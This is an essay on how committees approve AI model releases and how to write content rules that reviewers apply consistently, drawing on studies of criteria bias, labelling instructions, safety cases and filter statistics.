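Even well-chosen criteria won't help if reviewers can change them to fit the case. Uhlmann and Cohen's *Constructed Criteria* (2005) is the classic study of this. Participants assessed a man or a woman for a stereotypically male job, chief of police. They rated the man and the woman much the same on qualities such as toughness and communication skills, but decided that the job required whichever qualities the man had. When participants in a further experiment committed to their criteria before learning the candidate's gender, the discrimination disappeared.

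The main finding has not held up well. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020), including Uhlmann, repeated the basic study with a much larger sample. This time, male evaluators favoured women, especially if the researchers had first made them feel objective. Participants who considered themselves highly objective tended to choose criteria that suited the female candidate, the reverse of the original result. Tierney and colleagues suggest that some participants guessed the study's purpose or wanted to avoid seeming sexist. They didn't repeat the experiment on committing to criteria in advance, so that result still depends on a small study from twenty years ago.

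Better support for setting criteria in advance comes from another experiment that Tierney and colleagues reanalysed. Ebersole (2019) asked people about research comparing day care with care at home. One study used random assignment and another used statistical matching, and the two reached opposite conclusions. People who saw the results first found fault with the method of whichever study contradicted their beliefs. This bias disappeared among people who had to say which method was more valid before they saw any results.

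The reanalysis also separated what people believed from what they wanted to be true. Some parents thought home care was better for children but used day care themselves, so they had reason to hope they were wrong. They still judged the studies by their beliefs. Having more at stake did not reduce the bias either, since actual parents were as biased as people who only expected to have children.

This experiment is closer to release review than the hiring study is. A reviewer who believes a model is harmless might respond to an alarming result by pointing out that the "novices" in the test had taken chemistry at university. If the result had been reassuring, she might never have checked. Reviewers should therefore approve each test's design and passing score before they see the results. If beliefs matter as much as this experiment suggests, even reviewers with nothing to gain from a launch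 need this protection.

The comparison is limited because Ebersole's participants chose between two familiar methods, whereas tests of AI models sometimes reveal behaviour that nobody thought to write a criterion for. Ignoring a serious problem because no criterion covers it would be foolish, so the committee should be able to change a criterion late, as long as it records what prompted the change and what its verdict would have been under the old version.

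### What reviewers should see, and when

Receiving information too early can distort a decision. In *Prior and Prejudice* (2021), Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues asked 133 novice reviewers, mostly graduate students, to assess 19 computer science papers. They told some reviewers that another venue had rejected the paper. Those reviewers gave it an overall score about 0.8 points lower on a ten-point scale.

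A previous rejection is a reasonable clue to a paper's quality, so some of this drop may be justified. But review organisers usually want a fresh opinion, and they don't get one if each reviewer partly repeats the last. AI approvals have the same problem, because committees often know that a filter failed its last test or that a respected colleague supports the release. Experienced reviewers may be less easily influenced than students. Hiding a model's history altogether would also be dangerous for safety decisions, since a reviewer needs to check whether the team fixed the earlier fault. Reviewers could record a first assessment before seeing the history, then read the history and explain any change to their assessment.

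The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony developed a fuller procedure, the mediating assessments protocol, which they described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). A mediating assessment is a rating of one aspect of a decision, which people make before they judge the whole. For the release of an AI model, the protocol would go roughly like this:

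1. Before the evidence arrives, the committee chooses a handful of aspects to assess, such as dangerous capabilities, the quality of the filter, monitoring after release and the security of the model.
2. Different people investigate each aspect and write a chapter on it. At the end of the chapter, they rate how strongly its evidence favours or opposes release, leaving aside how important the topic is and what the other chapters contain.
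3. At the meeting, the committee starts with any aspect that could decide the matter alone. If the filter doesn't work, there may be no point in discussing the rest.
4. For each chapter, members first decide individually whether they accept the rating. Then they discuss it and agree on a rating as a group.
5. Nobody comments on the release as a whole until the committee has finished every chapter.
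6. The chair displays all the ratings together. Only then do members discuss the overall decision and vote.

Kahneman and colleagues advise against calculating the decision from a weighted average. They want experienced people to use their intuition, but only after looking at each part separately. Their approach also suits safety decisions, because excellent security shouldn't make up for a useless filter.

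The protocol extends research on job interviews. In 1956, Kahneman had interviewers in the Israeli army rate recruits on six separate traits. The average of those ratings predicted performance better than the interviewers' general impressions had. Adding an intuitive judgement at the end improved the prediction further. Dozens of later studies have found that structured interviews are more accurate than unstructured ones.

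There is much less evidence for the protocol itself. Members of a venture capital firm that adopted it reported that it saved time and led to some better investments, but measuring its effects will take years, according to the article in MIT Sloan Management Review. *The Mediating Assessments Protocol* says the method is mainly meant to reduce "noise", meaning random variation between judgements. If everyone on a committee is too optimistic about the same model, the protocol may make their judgements more consistent without correcting the optimism.

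For decisions that a company makes often, Kahneman and colleagues recommend rating each case against previous ones. An investor, for example, would ask whether a founder is among the best she has met. A team that approves dozens of filters could do this quite easily. The method is less reliable for a release committee, because the committee has few past cases and its latest model could have better safeguards than any before it and still not be safe enough.

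### How to challenge a safety case

A safety case has to combine chapters like these into a single argument. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and a reviewer can challenge each part.

Suppose the safety case claims that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack because it failed a set of hacking exercises. The reviewer can first ask whether the objective should be limited to "new kinds", since familiar attacks can also do a lot of damage. She can then ask whether the claim follows, assuming the evidence is true. It follows only if the exercises cover the skills attackers need and attackers couldn't get better results from the model than the testers did. To check the evidence itself, she can ask who ran the exercises and how hard they tried to make the model succeed. To check the scope, she can ask whether the claim would still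 hold if the company gave the model new tools next month.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects to a published template that places evidence directly under a claim of "no risk of novel Cyberattack" without an argument connecting the two. The missing argument often contains the weakest assumptions.

Someone who didn't write the safety case should challenge it. One influential proposal would have reviewers read it alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical. They point out that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, and that authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. But that rejection doesn't show that risk cases would be useless as an addition to safety cases. A few pages setting out the best argument against a release would take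 little effort to write, and would give the committee something to compare with the team's account.

Feakins and colleagues criticize present AI safety cases more broadly for beginning too late. In aviation, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the aircraft goes out of service. An engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the tests at the end are one part of the argument. But many AI safety cases argue that a finished model is safe because tests failed to find anything wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues warn that this could lead to "paper safety", where the document is a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision people have already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse, and has argued that developers should concentrate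 on collecting evidence.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics in other industries have said that safety cases give false assurance, but they reply that writing out the argument makes its faults easier for the developer and outsiders to find. A company can follow its safety framework perfectly and still release a dangerous model if the framework sets the wrong thresholds. In a safety case, the company also has to explain why staying below those thresholds keeps the risk acceptable. Because a safety case doesn't prescribe particular tests, developers can adapt it as the models change.

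Neither supporters nor critics of safety cases have much data. Buhl and colleagues note that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that such evidence is hard to produce. Most practitioners consider them effective, but they may be biased because they write and review safety cases for a living.

The disagreement depends largely on whether arguing for a system's safety helps people notice problems or explain them away. Ebersole's experiment gives some reason to worry, because the people who write a safety case usually believe in the system already. It also suggests a remedy. If the team has to write down its argument before training ends, and say which results would defeat it, the results have a fair chance of changing the conclusion. Feakins and colleagues also want to start the safety case early, mainly so that it can influence the design. They want to keep safety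 cases, and they credit the existing AI work with rigorous testing methods.

### Approving a filter

Most of these choices come up when a company approves a single filter. Suppose the company's written criterion is that the filter must catch at least 90% of the messages that break a rule. The company tests the filter on 100,000 messages, and it flags 2,930 of them. The definition of a violation affects both the share of violations the filter catches and its precision.

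| | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that break the rule | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Messages flagged | 2,930 | 2,930 |
| Flags that are right | 950 | 1,250 |
| Share of violations caught | 95% | 62.5% |
| Share of flags that are right | 32% | 43% |
| Share of permitted messages flagged | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Result against the 90% bar | Pass | Fail |

The broad definition adds 1,000 violations, and the filter catches only 300 of them. Its sensitivity, d′, appears to fall from about 3.7 to about 2.4, although the filter itself hasn't changed. The approver has to know which definition the company will enforce and make sure that the test used it. The company should choose the definition before the test, because afterwards someone who wants the filter to pass can find a good reason to prefer the narrow one.

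If the company had instead required only that at least 40% of flags be correct, the verdicts would have been reversed, with the filter failing under the narrow definition and passing under the broad one. Requiring the filter to catch a minimum share of violations also doesn't limit how many permitted messages it flags, which is 1,980 under the narrow definition. A sensible instruction would limit both missed violations and wrongly flagged messages.

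The table can only be filled in if someone knows how many violations the filter missed. To find out, people have to read messages that it didn't flag. Under the narrow definition, there are 50 violations among 97,070 unflagged messages, or about one in 1,900. If reviewers read a random sample of 2,000, they have more than a one-in-three chance of finding none, and might report that the filter catches everything. By default, the approver should treat the 90% criterion as unmet if the company hasn't checked enough unflagged messages to estimate what the filter misses.

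The strength of proof matters too. Suppose the test had included only 100 violations and the filter caught 95 of them. The catch rate is still 95%, but a filter that really catches 90% of violations would do at least this well about 6% of the time. If the instructions require 95% confidence that the filter catches at least 90% of violations, this result narrowly fails, while 950 caught out of 1,000 passes easily. If the instructions state the required catch rate but not the confidence level, the approver has to decide whether a small test is good enough.

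### A sample sign-off form

The form below is for a fictional chatbot, Model K, which has a filter for dangerous questions about biology. The committee fills in the first part before it sees any results. The figures are only examples.

| **Before the results** | |
|---|---|
| Question | Can we offer Model K version 1.2 to the public, with the biology filter on, without giving novices meaningful help towards a biological weapon? |
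| Scope | Text chat in English, for six months |
| Criteria | The filter catches at least 90% of violations under version 4 of the biology rule and flags no more than 3% of permitted messages. Novices with Model K complete at most one more step of a harmless stand-in task than novices without it. |
| Evidence admitted | All test runs on version 1.2, including failures, and one report by outside testers |
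| If evidence is missing | No filter or novice results: no release. No outside report: release to verified laboratories only. |
| Who has to prove it | The release team. Reviewers don't have to prove that the model is dangerous. |
| Strength of proof | 95% statistical confidence for the filter criteria. Overall, each reviewer must be at least 95% sure, because management considers a wrongful approval 19 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. |
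| One reviewer's objection | Pauses the release until the team answers in writing. Any reviewer can veto the release if the team tested the wrong version. |
| **After the results** | |
| Individual ratings | Each reviewer's rating on each criterion, before discussion |
| Changes to the criteria | What changed, why, and the verdict under the old version |
| Best argument against release | Written by someone outside the release team, with the team's answer |
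| Decision | Approve, approve with limits, or refuse, with the reasons and any dissent |
| Remaining risk | What could still go wrong, and the name of the person who accepts it |
| Approval ends early if | The company adds tools, widens access, changes the filter or rewrites the biology rule |

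## Writing content rules that reviewers apply alike

The sign-off form for Model K requires the filter to catch 90% of violations "under version 4 of the biology rule". If two reviewers read version 4 differently, the filter's score depends on which of them labelled the test examples. Researchers have studied this problem more closely than most other problems in the approval process.

### An opinion or the application of a rule

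Whoever writes the instructions has to choose between asking reviewers for their own view of a message (descriptive labelling) and asking them to apply a rule whether or not they agree with it (prescriptive labelling). *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) introduced these terms and compared the approaches in a small experiment.

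Sixty people in the UK, in three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second group decided whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. They had detailed guidelines and were asked to ignore their own feelings. The third group answered the same question as the second, but had only a short definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group or its members.

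| Instructions | Average agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own opinion | 74% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

On the corrected scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average of 74% is only slightly above chance, since people giving the same mix of answers at random would have agreed about two-thirds of the time.

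People given the short definition disagreed as much as people asked for their opinions, and there was no systematic difference in which tweets they disagreed about. They probably relied on their own views. Giving reviewers a one-sentence summary of a rule may therefore produce decisions that appear to apply the rule but reflect the reviewers' own opinions.

The gap might be smaller on ordinary posts, because Röttger and colleagues used only tweets on which an earlier set of labellers had split two to one. Reviewers can also apply a bad rule consistently, so high agreement doesn't mean the guidelines are right.

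There are good reasons to keep disagreement in some datasets. Röttger and colleagues cite research that found non-Black people were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and that young adults and LGBTQ+ people were more likely to rate random comments as toxic. A majority vote would hide these patterns and could discard a minority group's view of abuse aimed at it. But surveying opinion well takes dozens or even hundreds of people for each message, which few projects can afford. It's also hard to tell a sincere minority opinion from a careless click.

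A company that enforces a policy has a stronger reason to remove disagreement, since users can fairly expect the same post to be treated the same way from one day to the next. Under prescriptive labelling, a disagreement means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule is inadequate, and the company can fix either. Outsiders can also read a written rule and object to it. The drawback is that someone has to choose whose view becomes the rule.

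Descriptive labels, which record reviewers' own opinions, are the wrong kind for testing a filter, because the approver wants to know whether the filter enforces the policy. They are more useful before a rule is written, when a company can ask a varied group for their opinions, find the posts they disagree on, and settle those cases in the rule's text. Röttger and colleagues think the worst option is not to choose between collecting opinions and applying a policy, because the resulting labels neither represent a range of opinion nor apply one policy consistently.

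### The parts of a usable rule

A rule has to specify what reviewers are judging, preferably on every screen. Some raters in the study by Oesterling and colleagues judged the user even though they were told to judge the chatbot's reply. The question "Does the chatbot's reply break the rule?" is harder to misread than "Is this conversation safe?"

Reviewers sometimes need to check two texts for different purposes. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) describes four rules that two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology corrected and finalised for mental-health chatbots. Under one rule, the user's message determines whether the chatbot must provide a crisis number, and the chatbot's reply determines whether it has done so.

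In a pilot, two clinicians independently marked which of four rules applied to each of 19 messages. They agreed on 15 of the 19 for the crisis rule, the lowest agreement for any of the rules. All four disagreements came from two questions of definition that the draft had left open. One was whether "harm to self" included self-injury without suicidal intent. One clinician then decided in writing that self-injury required a crisis number but disordered eating alone did not. Four disagreements are very few, but the method is worth copying. If a supervisor had only picked a winner in each case, both questions would have remained open for the next batch.

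Definitions can also be too exact. Under the finished rule, a reply passes only if it contains "988" or "911", the American crisis and emergency numbers. A reply that only advises the user to "call a crisis line" fails, and so would one that gives someone in Britain the correct British number. Any two reviewers would apply this definition alike, but Lyu and colleagues warn that other countries would need their own list.

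Exceptions need the same care, including those the company rejects. Another of the clinicians' rules forbids replies that give numerical targets to people with disordered eating. A chatbot breaks this rule if it quotes a calorie figure, even to argue that the figure is too low. Some reviewers would surely have excused that reply as helpful. The clinicians considered the question and kept the stricter reading, so reviewers no longer have to guess.

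Borderline examples work best in pairs that differ in one respect. Under the crisis rule, "I can't take it anymore" signals a crisis if the user is talking about life, but not if they are talking about a breakup. A reviewer can learn more from that pair than from two obvious cases because it shows which feature changes the verdict.

The instructions must also put the questions in order and explain how to combine the answers, including whether a post that meets four conditions out of five meets enough. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges that compared answers using checklists. Some judges found that an answer failed a mandatory condition but chose it anyway because it did well on other items. A human reviewer could easily do the same if the instructions don't distinguish a requirement from a point in an answer's favour.

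Finally, reviewers need a way to say that they are unsure, and the company needs to decide what happens when they do. In Lyu and colleagues' system, a language model answered factual questions about each conversation, and a program applied the clinicians' rules to the answers. When the model couldn't determine a fact, the program assumed the more dangerous possibility.

On 500 borderline health questions, this default had a greater effect than most of the rules. The system blocked 80 replies and added a referral to a professional to another 364, in 359 cases because it couldn't determine how distressed or impaired the user was. The other 56 replies went through unchanged. Treating unclear facts as harmless would have blocked 24 replies and left 471 unchanged. If every conversation with an unclear fact had gone to a person, someone would have had to read 431 of the 500. The clinicians saw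 these drawbacks and kept the cautious default, which is defensible for people who may be in crisis. Lyu and colleagues still don't consider the system ready for users.

The model's instructions left unclear whether to mark a message with no sign of distress as "none" or "can't tell". Human reviewers need that distinction too. An "unsure" button is more useful if reviewers also record whether context is missing, the rule is unclear or the case is close. Someone can then fetch the context, clarify the rule or get a second opinion.

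### Rewriting a vague rule

Reviewers applying a rule such as "Remove offensive content unless it has educational value" might disagree about who has to be offended, whether swearing counts, and whether a racist who claims to be teaching history qualifies for the exception.

A better version would begin: "A post breaks this rule if it attacks people because of their race, religion, sex, sexuality or disability. Judge the whole post, including images and captions. Read the message it answers for context, but don't judge that message." Reviewers would then work through these questions.

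| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can you understand the whole post and any message it answers? | Go to 2 | Choose "unsure: missing context" |
| 2. Does the post contain a slur, an insult, a threat or a call to exclude people? | Go to 3 | Allow |
| 3. Are those words or images aimed at people because of their race, religion, sex, sexuality or disability? | Go to 4 | Allow under this rule, and check the harassment rule |
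| 4. Is the author using the words only about themselves? | Allow | Go to 5 |
| 5. Is the author quoting or showing someone else's words or images? | Go to 6 | Remove |
| 6. Does the author report, explain or criticise this material without endorsing it? | Allow | Remove |

If a teacher posts a 1930s propaganda poster that attacks a religious minority and explains how the propaganda worked, the answer to question 6 is yes and the post stays up. If someone posts the same poster with the caption "They were right", the reviewer removes it. If the poster has no caption, the answer to question 6 is no, so the reviewer removes it too.

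A museum might reasonably object to that last result. The platform could allow uncaptioned historical material, or tell reviewers to check whether the account belongs to a museum. Any of these choices would work, but the platform has to pick one so that reviewers don't each decide for themselves. Question 4 settles a similar case. Without it, reviewers following the sequence would remove posts in which people reclaim a slur by using it about themselves.

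Longer sequences of questions give reviewers more chances to disagree. If two reviewers agree on each of six questions 95% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will answer all six alike 74% of the time. Their agreement on the verdict should be higher, since most posts get a verdict before the last question and reviewers who answer differently can still reach the same verdict. Even so, rule writers should remove any question that never changes a verdict.

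A more serious objection is that splitting a rule into factual questions can produce too many violations, as it did in the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues. In that experiment, any "yes" counted as a violation, whereas here a "yes" to question 2 only leads to further questions, and reviewers can read the rule throughout. These differences should reduce the problem, but nobody has tested this sequence. One precaution is to show reviewers the resulting verdict and ask whether it fits the rule. If many think it doesn't, the sequence probably needs correcting.

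Some evidence from a test of a language model also supports asking separate questions. Lyu and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 the full text of the clinicians' rules and asked it to judge replies. Of 65 replies that contained a recognised crisis number, it faulted 55 for not having one. When they asked it only whether the reply contained a recognised resource, it answered correctly for 54 of those 55.

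Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) go further in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, proposing that reviewers record only which clause of the guidelines fits each post. A fixed table, hidden from reviewers, would then convert the clause into a label. If two reviewers disagree, their supervisor can see which clause each relied on. The company can also change the table later without paying to have the posts reviewed again. In the earlier example of a filter that passed under a narrow definition and failed under a broad one, recording clauses could have given the approver both scores from one round of labelling.

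Ruggeri and colleagues hide the labels because a reviewer who can see them might choose a verdict first and then look for a clause to justify it. That's a sensible worry, but reviewers who can't see the consequences may report too many violations. The proposal includes no experiment showing which problem is worse. Asking for the clause first and showing the verdict afterwards seems a reasonable compromise.

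### Longer, shorter and better instructions

Adding detail to guidelines is not a general solution, although it worked very well in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. In *Investigating Causal Effects of Instructions in Crowdsourced Claim Matching* (2020), 204 people decided whether a fact-check was relevant to a news headline, for eight pairs on US immigration. Everyone received basic instructions. Some also received written examples, and others received the examples with an infographic.

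People with basic instructions got 4.7 of the eight pairs right on average, compared with 5.1 for each of the other groups, an improvement the researchers considered too small to matter in practice. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.23 with the basic instructions and about 0.15 with the additions. But confidence rose by more than three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale, so these workers would probably have told a manager that the new instructions had helped.

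The experiment had only eight items, and three researchers chose the answers that counted as correct, sometimes by majority vote when they disagreed. That may explain the result. The hate speech guidelines gave people criteria to apply, while the examples of relevant headlines illustrated an idea that the researchers found hard to define. Longer instructions won't help reviewers if the people writing a rule can't agree on how it applies to specific cases.

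Shortening guidelines doesn't by itself make people apply them more consistently. In *Does the Community Understand the Community Guidelines?*, Quint, Theocharis and colleagues (2026) asked participants to judge whether posts broke the rules of ten platforms. Their interpretations were inconsistent, especially for platforms with longer documents. Because longer documents may contain more complicated rules, the researchers ran a second experiment with shortened versions of Meta's guidelines. Disagreement didn't fall when they reduced the length without simplifying the rules. The participants judged as ordinary users, and trained reviewers might do better. Still, removing an unnecessary condition from a rule is likely to help more than removing words.

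The choice of criteria can matter far more than their number. Zhang and colleagues studied rubrics, checklists of yes-or-no questions for deciding which of two AI answers is better. Two people judged 100 pairs of answers using rubrics written by human experts and rubrics generated by Gemini, Google's language model. They chose the right answer 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% with the generated ones, where guessing would give 50%.

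In one case, a user wanted a program to convert database queries "to handle all the cases", which is impossible. The experts' rubric rewarded admitting this. The generated rubric required particular software tools and patterns, so it favoured an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything. Its questions were specific, but reviewers could have agreed on every one and still chosen the worse answer.

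Two judges are a tiny sample, and Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, such as ones where the worse answer was longer or better formatted. But with AI judges instead of people, human-written rubrics beat model-written ones by 22 to 28 percentage points across seven models. Newer models may write better rubrics, but a company that lets a model draft a content rule should check the draft on cases where the obvious verdict is wrong.

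The experts' method of writing rubrics is also useful for content rules. Two people independently drafted criteria from the user's request without seeing the answers, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to a favourite answer. Each criterion tested one thing. A senior reviewer then merged the drafts and kept only the criteria that had consensus.

### Who reads the rule

A rule can also affect groups of reviewers differently. For *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022) recruited 1,013 Americans in four groups: liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men. The participants labelled 600 sentences about cloning and the minimum wage, using one of four guidelines for deciding whether a sentence contained an argument. The researchers adapted three guidelines from earlier studies and reconstructed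 the fourth from a published description. The least demanding guideline required only an opinionated claim, while the strictest required evidence that clearly supported or opposed a position.

Under three of the guidelines, the share of sentences that people marked as arguments differed significantly by politics and by gender, with conservative men marking the most. Under the least demanding guideline, there were no significant differences in that share, but agreement between groups on individual sentences was low there too. The groups marked similar numbers of sentences but often chose different ones, so a company that compared only the totals might conclude too readily that the guideline is fair and clear.

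Complexity didn't explain the pattern, so simplifying a guideline won't necessarily make it neutral. The differences between groups could be larger or smaller when reviewers look for abuse instead of arguments. A company should test a draft rule on reviewers from different backgrounds and compare how often and where they find violations. If it tests the draft only on its own policy team, the team may agree because its members share an outlook rather than because the rule is clear.

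Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues found signs that this had happened to an existing dataset. Under three of the four guidelines, the liberal participants' labels matched the dataset's original labels best, which suggests that the original labellers were mostly liberal. Models trained on the original labels did worst at predicting the judgements of conservative men.

### The layout of the task

In the experiment by Kern and colleagues, both the order of the questions and the number of screens mattered. All five layouts covered the same 3,000 tweets.

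| Layout | Marked as hate speech | Marked as offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

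People who saw both questions on one screen applied both labels least often. Kern and colleagues suspect this layout is the most common in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. Asking about hate speech first also produced more hate speech labels than asking about it second. An earlier experiment they cite found a larger effect, in which people marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

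The labels for individual tweets also differed between layouts. Kern and colleagues compared the majority labels from each pair of layouts and found that agreement on hate speech, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.48 to 0.60. Some of the disagreement would have occurred even if the same layout had been repeated, because each majority came from only three people.

Because of these differences, a company should choose one layout and keep it. If last year's test used one screen and this year's uses two, a change in the filter's score may come from the layout rather than the filter. The results don't show which layout is best, because nobody knows how many of the tweets "really" contained hate speech.

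### When the examples become the rule

Quint and colleagues recommend clearer guidance with more examples, which most reviewers would probably welcome. But people may learn the examples and ignore the rule. *Investigating Causal Effects of Instructions in Crowdsourced Claim Matching* cites 1986 research by the psychologists Jo-Anne LeFevre and Peter Dixon on people who disregarded written instructions when examples were present.

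The examples that accompany a rule should include violations that look harmless and permitted posts that look bad. If a rule forbids attacks on religious groups and all five of its examples contain slurs, a reviewer may start looking for slurs and overlook a politely worded demand to bar a religious group from public office. Each example should come with the reason for its verdict, so that reviewers can apply the same reasoning to new cases.

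If an example contradicts the company's principles, reviewers may well follow the example. Meta had to explain such passages in August 2025, after Reuters obtained an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It had more than 200 pages and defined which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*. Some passages permitted romantic conversation with children. Computing's *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors* described an example of what a chatbot could tell a young child.

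The Taipei Times (2025) reported, citing the document itself, that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, including the company's chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. It called their inclusion an error, which US senator Edward Markey, in *letter to meta on ai chatbots*, found hard to accept because so many people had approved the document.

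Better agreement would have made this problem worse. Contractors who followed the passages faithfully would have agreed with each other, so a consistency test would have found nothing wrong. The public accounts don't explain how the passages got through approval. Perhaps the approvers read the general principles and skimmed the examples, which is easy to do with 200 pages. Or they may have read the examples and accepted them, which would be much more troubling.

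A company can guard against skimming by giving approvers the examples with the verdicts removed. Each approver decides the cases alone and then compares their answers with the draft. If the document is very long, they could decide every example involving children or serious physical harm, plus a random sample of the rest. An approver who would forbid something the draft allows will then discover the disagreement before any reviewer has to apply the rule.

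## Finding the unwritten criteria that content reviewers use

Two reviewers can read the same rule and study the same examples, and still decide partly by criteria the company never wrote down. One may be stricter about clumsy spelling and the other about a chatbot that sounds cold, and they may not realise they are doing this.

### How unwritten criteria change labels

In an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues, people who judged directly whether a rule had been broken found fewer violations than people who only recorded the facts. The first group was probably weighing something the rule didn't mention, such as how serious the breach was. The kind of label used could affect a trained model more than the size of the dataset did. Models trained on direct judgements were also better at predicting what people would decide, according to the University of Toronto Faculty of Law. An unwritten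 criterion therefore isn't always a fault, since many people here seem to have shared one and would have disagreed with decisions made by models that missed it.

Other unwritten criteria are harder to defend. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had 637 people each rate the safety of about 50 AI-generated images, shown with their prompts. The instructions didn't mention image quality, but some raters treated distorted faces as a sign of harm. One said a distorted face was "indicative of pain", while another dismissed the same kind of fault as harmless. Some raters also judged the prompt, although the instructions told them to focus on the image. These findings come from raters' written comments, so they show that image quality affected some ratings but not how many.

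The raters gave separate scores for how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought other people would find it. On a scale from 0 to 4, men averaged 0.77 for themselves and 1.13 for others, and women averaged 0.98 and 1.21. If a company asks only "Is this image harmful?", each reviewer has to decide whether to answer for themselves or for other people, and that decision will affect the score.

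A reviewer's beliefs can also act as an unwritten criterion. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, describe a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues on race and toxic language. Conservative raters, and raters who scored higher on racist beliefs, were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. A dialect is not evidence of abuse, so this criterion would be wrong even if most reviewers shared it.

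### Three psychiatrists and one rating scale

Experts can disagree too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. After practising together for 90 minutes, they scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight scales. Their average scores were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64. Agreement was poor on every scale, and they differed most over replies about hallucinations, suicide and self-harm.

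The largest gap was on "boundaries", which covers how clearly a reply explains the limits of an AI system and recommends professional help. A averaged 3.82 and C 2.13. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, and said in an interview that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested seeing a professional.

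Jafari and colleagues see this as a conflict of values about what AI should do, which better instructions can't resolve. But the wording of the scale could explain much of it. A score of 2 means "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while a 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care where needed. A reply that has no disclaimer, makes no diagnosis and tells the user to see a doctor meets half of each description. C seems to have based the score on the missing disclaimer, and A on the referral. Their views on AI may explain why they chose differently, but a better scale would have specified how to score such a reply.

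The psychiatrists' scores for the severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists relied on one overall impression of risk. They may be right, but raters also had to give a harmless reply 5 on both scales, which creates some correlation by itself. A fairer test would include only replies that at least one psychiatrist considered harmful.

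The paper is also inconsistent about which way these two scales run. Its discussion treats C's high harm scores as a sign that C saw the most danger, and fits them into a unified clinical philosophy. But on the printed scales, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. If C followed those scales, C thought the replies were safer than the other psychiatrists did, but often less helpful. It's easy to build a convincing story about a reviewer's hidden standards from scores, so the story needs checking.

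### Asking reviewers for their reasons

The simplest way to find an unwritten criterion is to ask reviewers. Comments and interviews can reveal considerations that nobody thought to look for. Wang and colleagues included an optional comment box, received 5,372 comments, and learned from them that image quality was one such consideration.

However, a third of the raters left no comments, while 14% commented on more than 20 images each. A company that counts comments will therefore learn mostly about the reviewers who comment often. Requiring a reason for every verdict would fix this but slow the work, and tired reviewers might just repeat the wording of the rule.

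Reviewers can also be wrong about their own reasons. Oesterling and colleagues cite psychological research from 1977, which found that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision and may invent an explanation afterwards. This is a good reason to check reviewers' explanations, but not to ignore them. For example, if C's account of the "boundaries" scores is right, the 28 replies that didn't get a 2 should mostly be the ones in which the chatbot said it was an AI, which someone could check in an hour.

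It helps to ask reviewers about particular cases soon after they decide them. "Why did you flag this one and pass that one?" is a better question than "What do you look for?", because the reviewer has to explain a difference between two actual decisions.

### Changing one feature at a time

A paired-case test uses two versions of a case that differ in one feature. If a reviewer's verdict changes, the feature probably caused it.

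Suppose a company makes a distorted copy of each of 100 harmless pictures and mixes all 200 images into a reviewer's normal work, with weeks between the two versions of a picture. The reviewer flags both versions of 3 pictures, neither version of 83, only the distorted version of 12, and only the original of 2. If distortion made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen only about 1.3% of the time. The reviewer is therefore very likely using image quality as a criterion, and distortion adds about 10 flags per 100 harmless pictures.

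Good pairs are hard to make because rewriting a post from African American English into standard English may also change its tone or meaning. The company could instead show all reviewers the original post and give half of them a note identifying the dialect. If the two groups reach different verdicts, the reviewers without the note were probably misreading the dialect.

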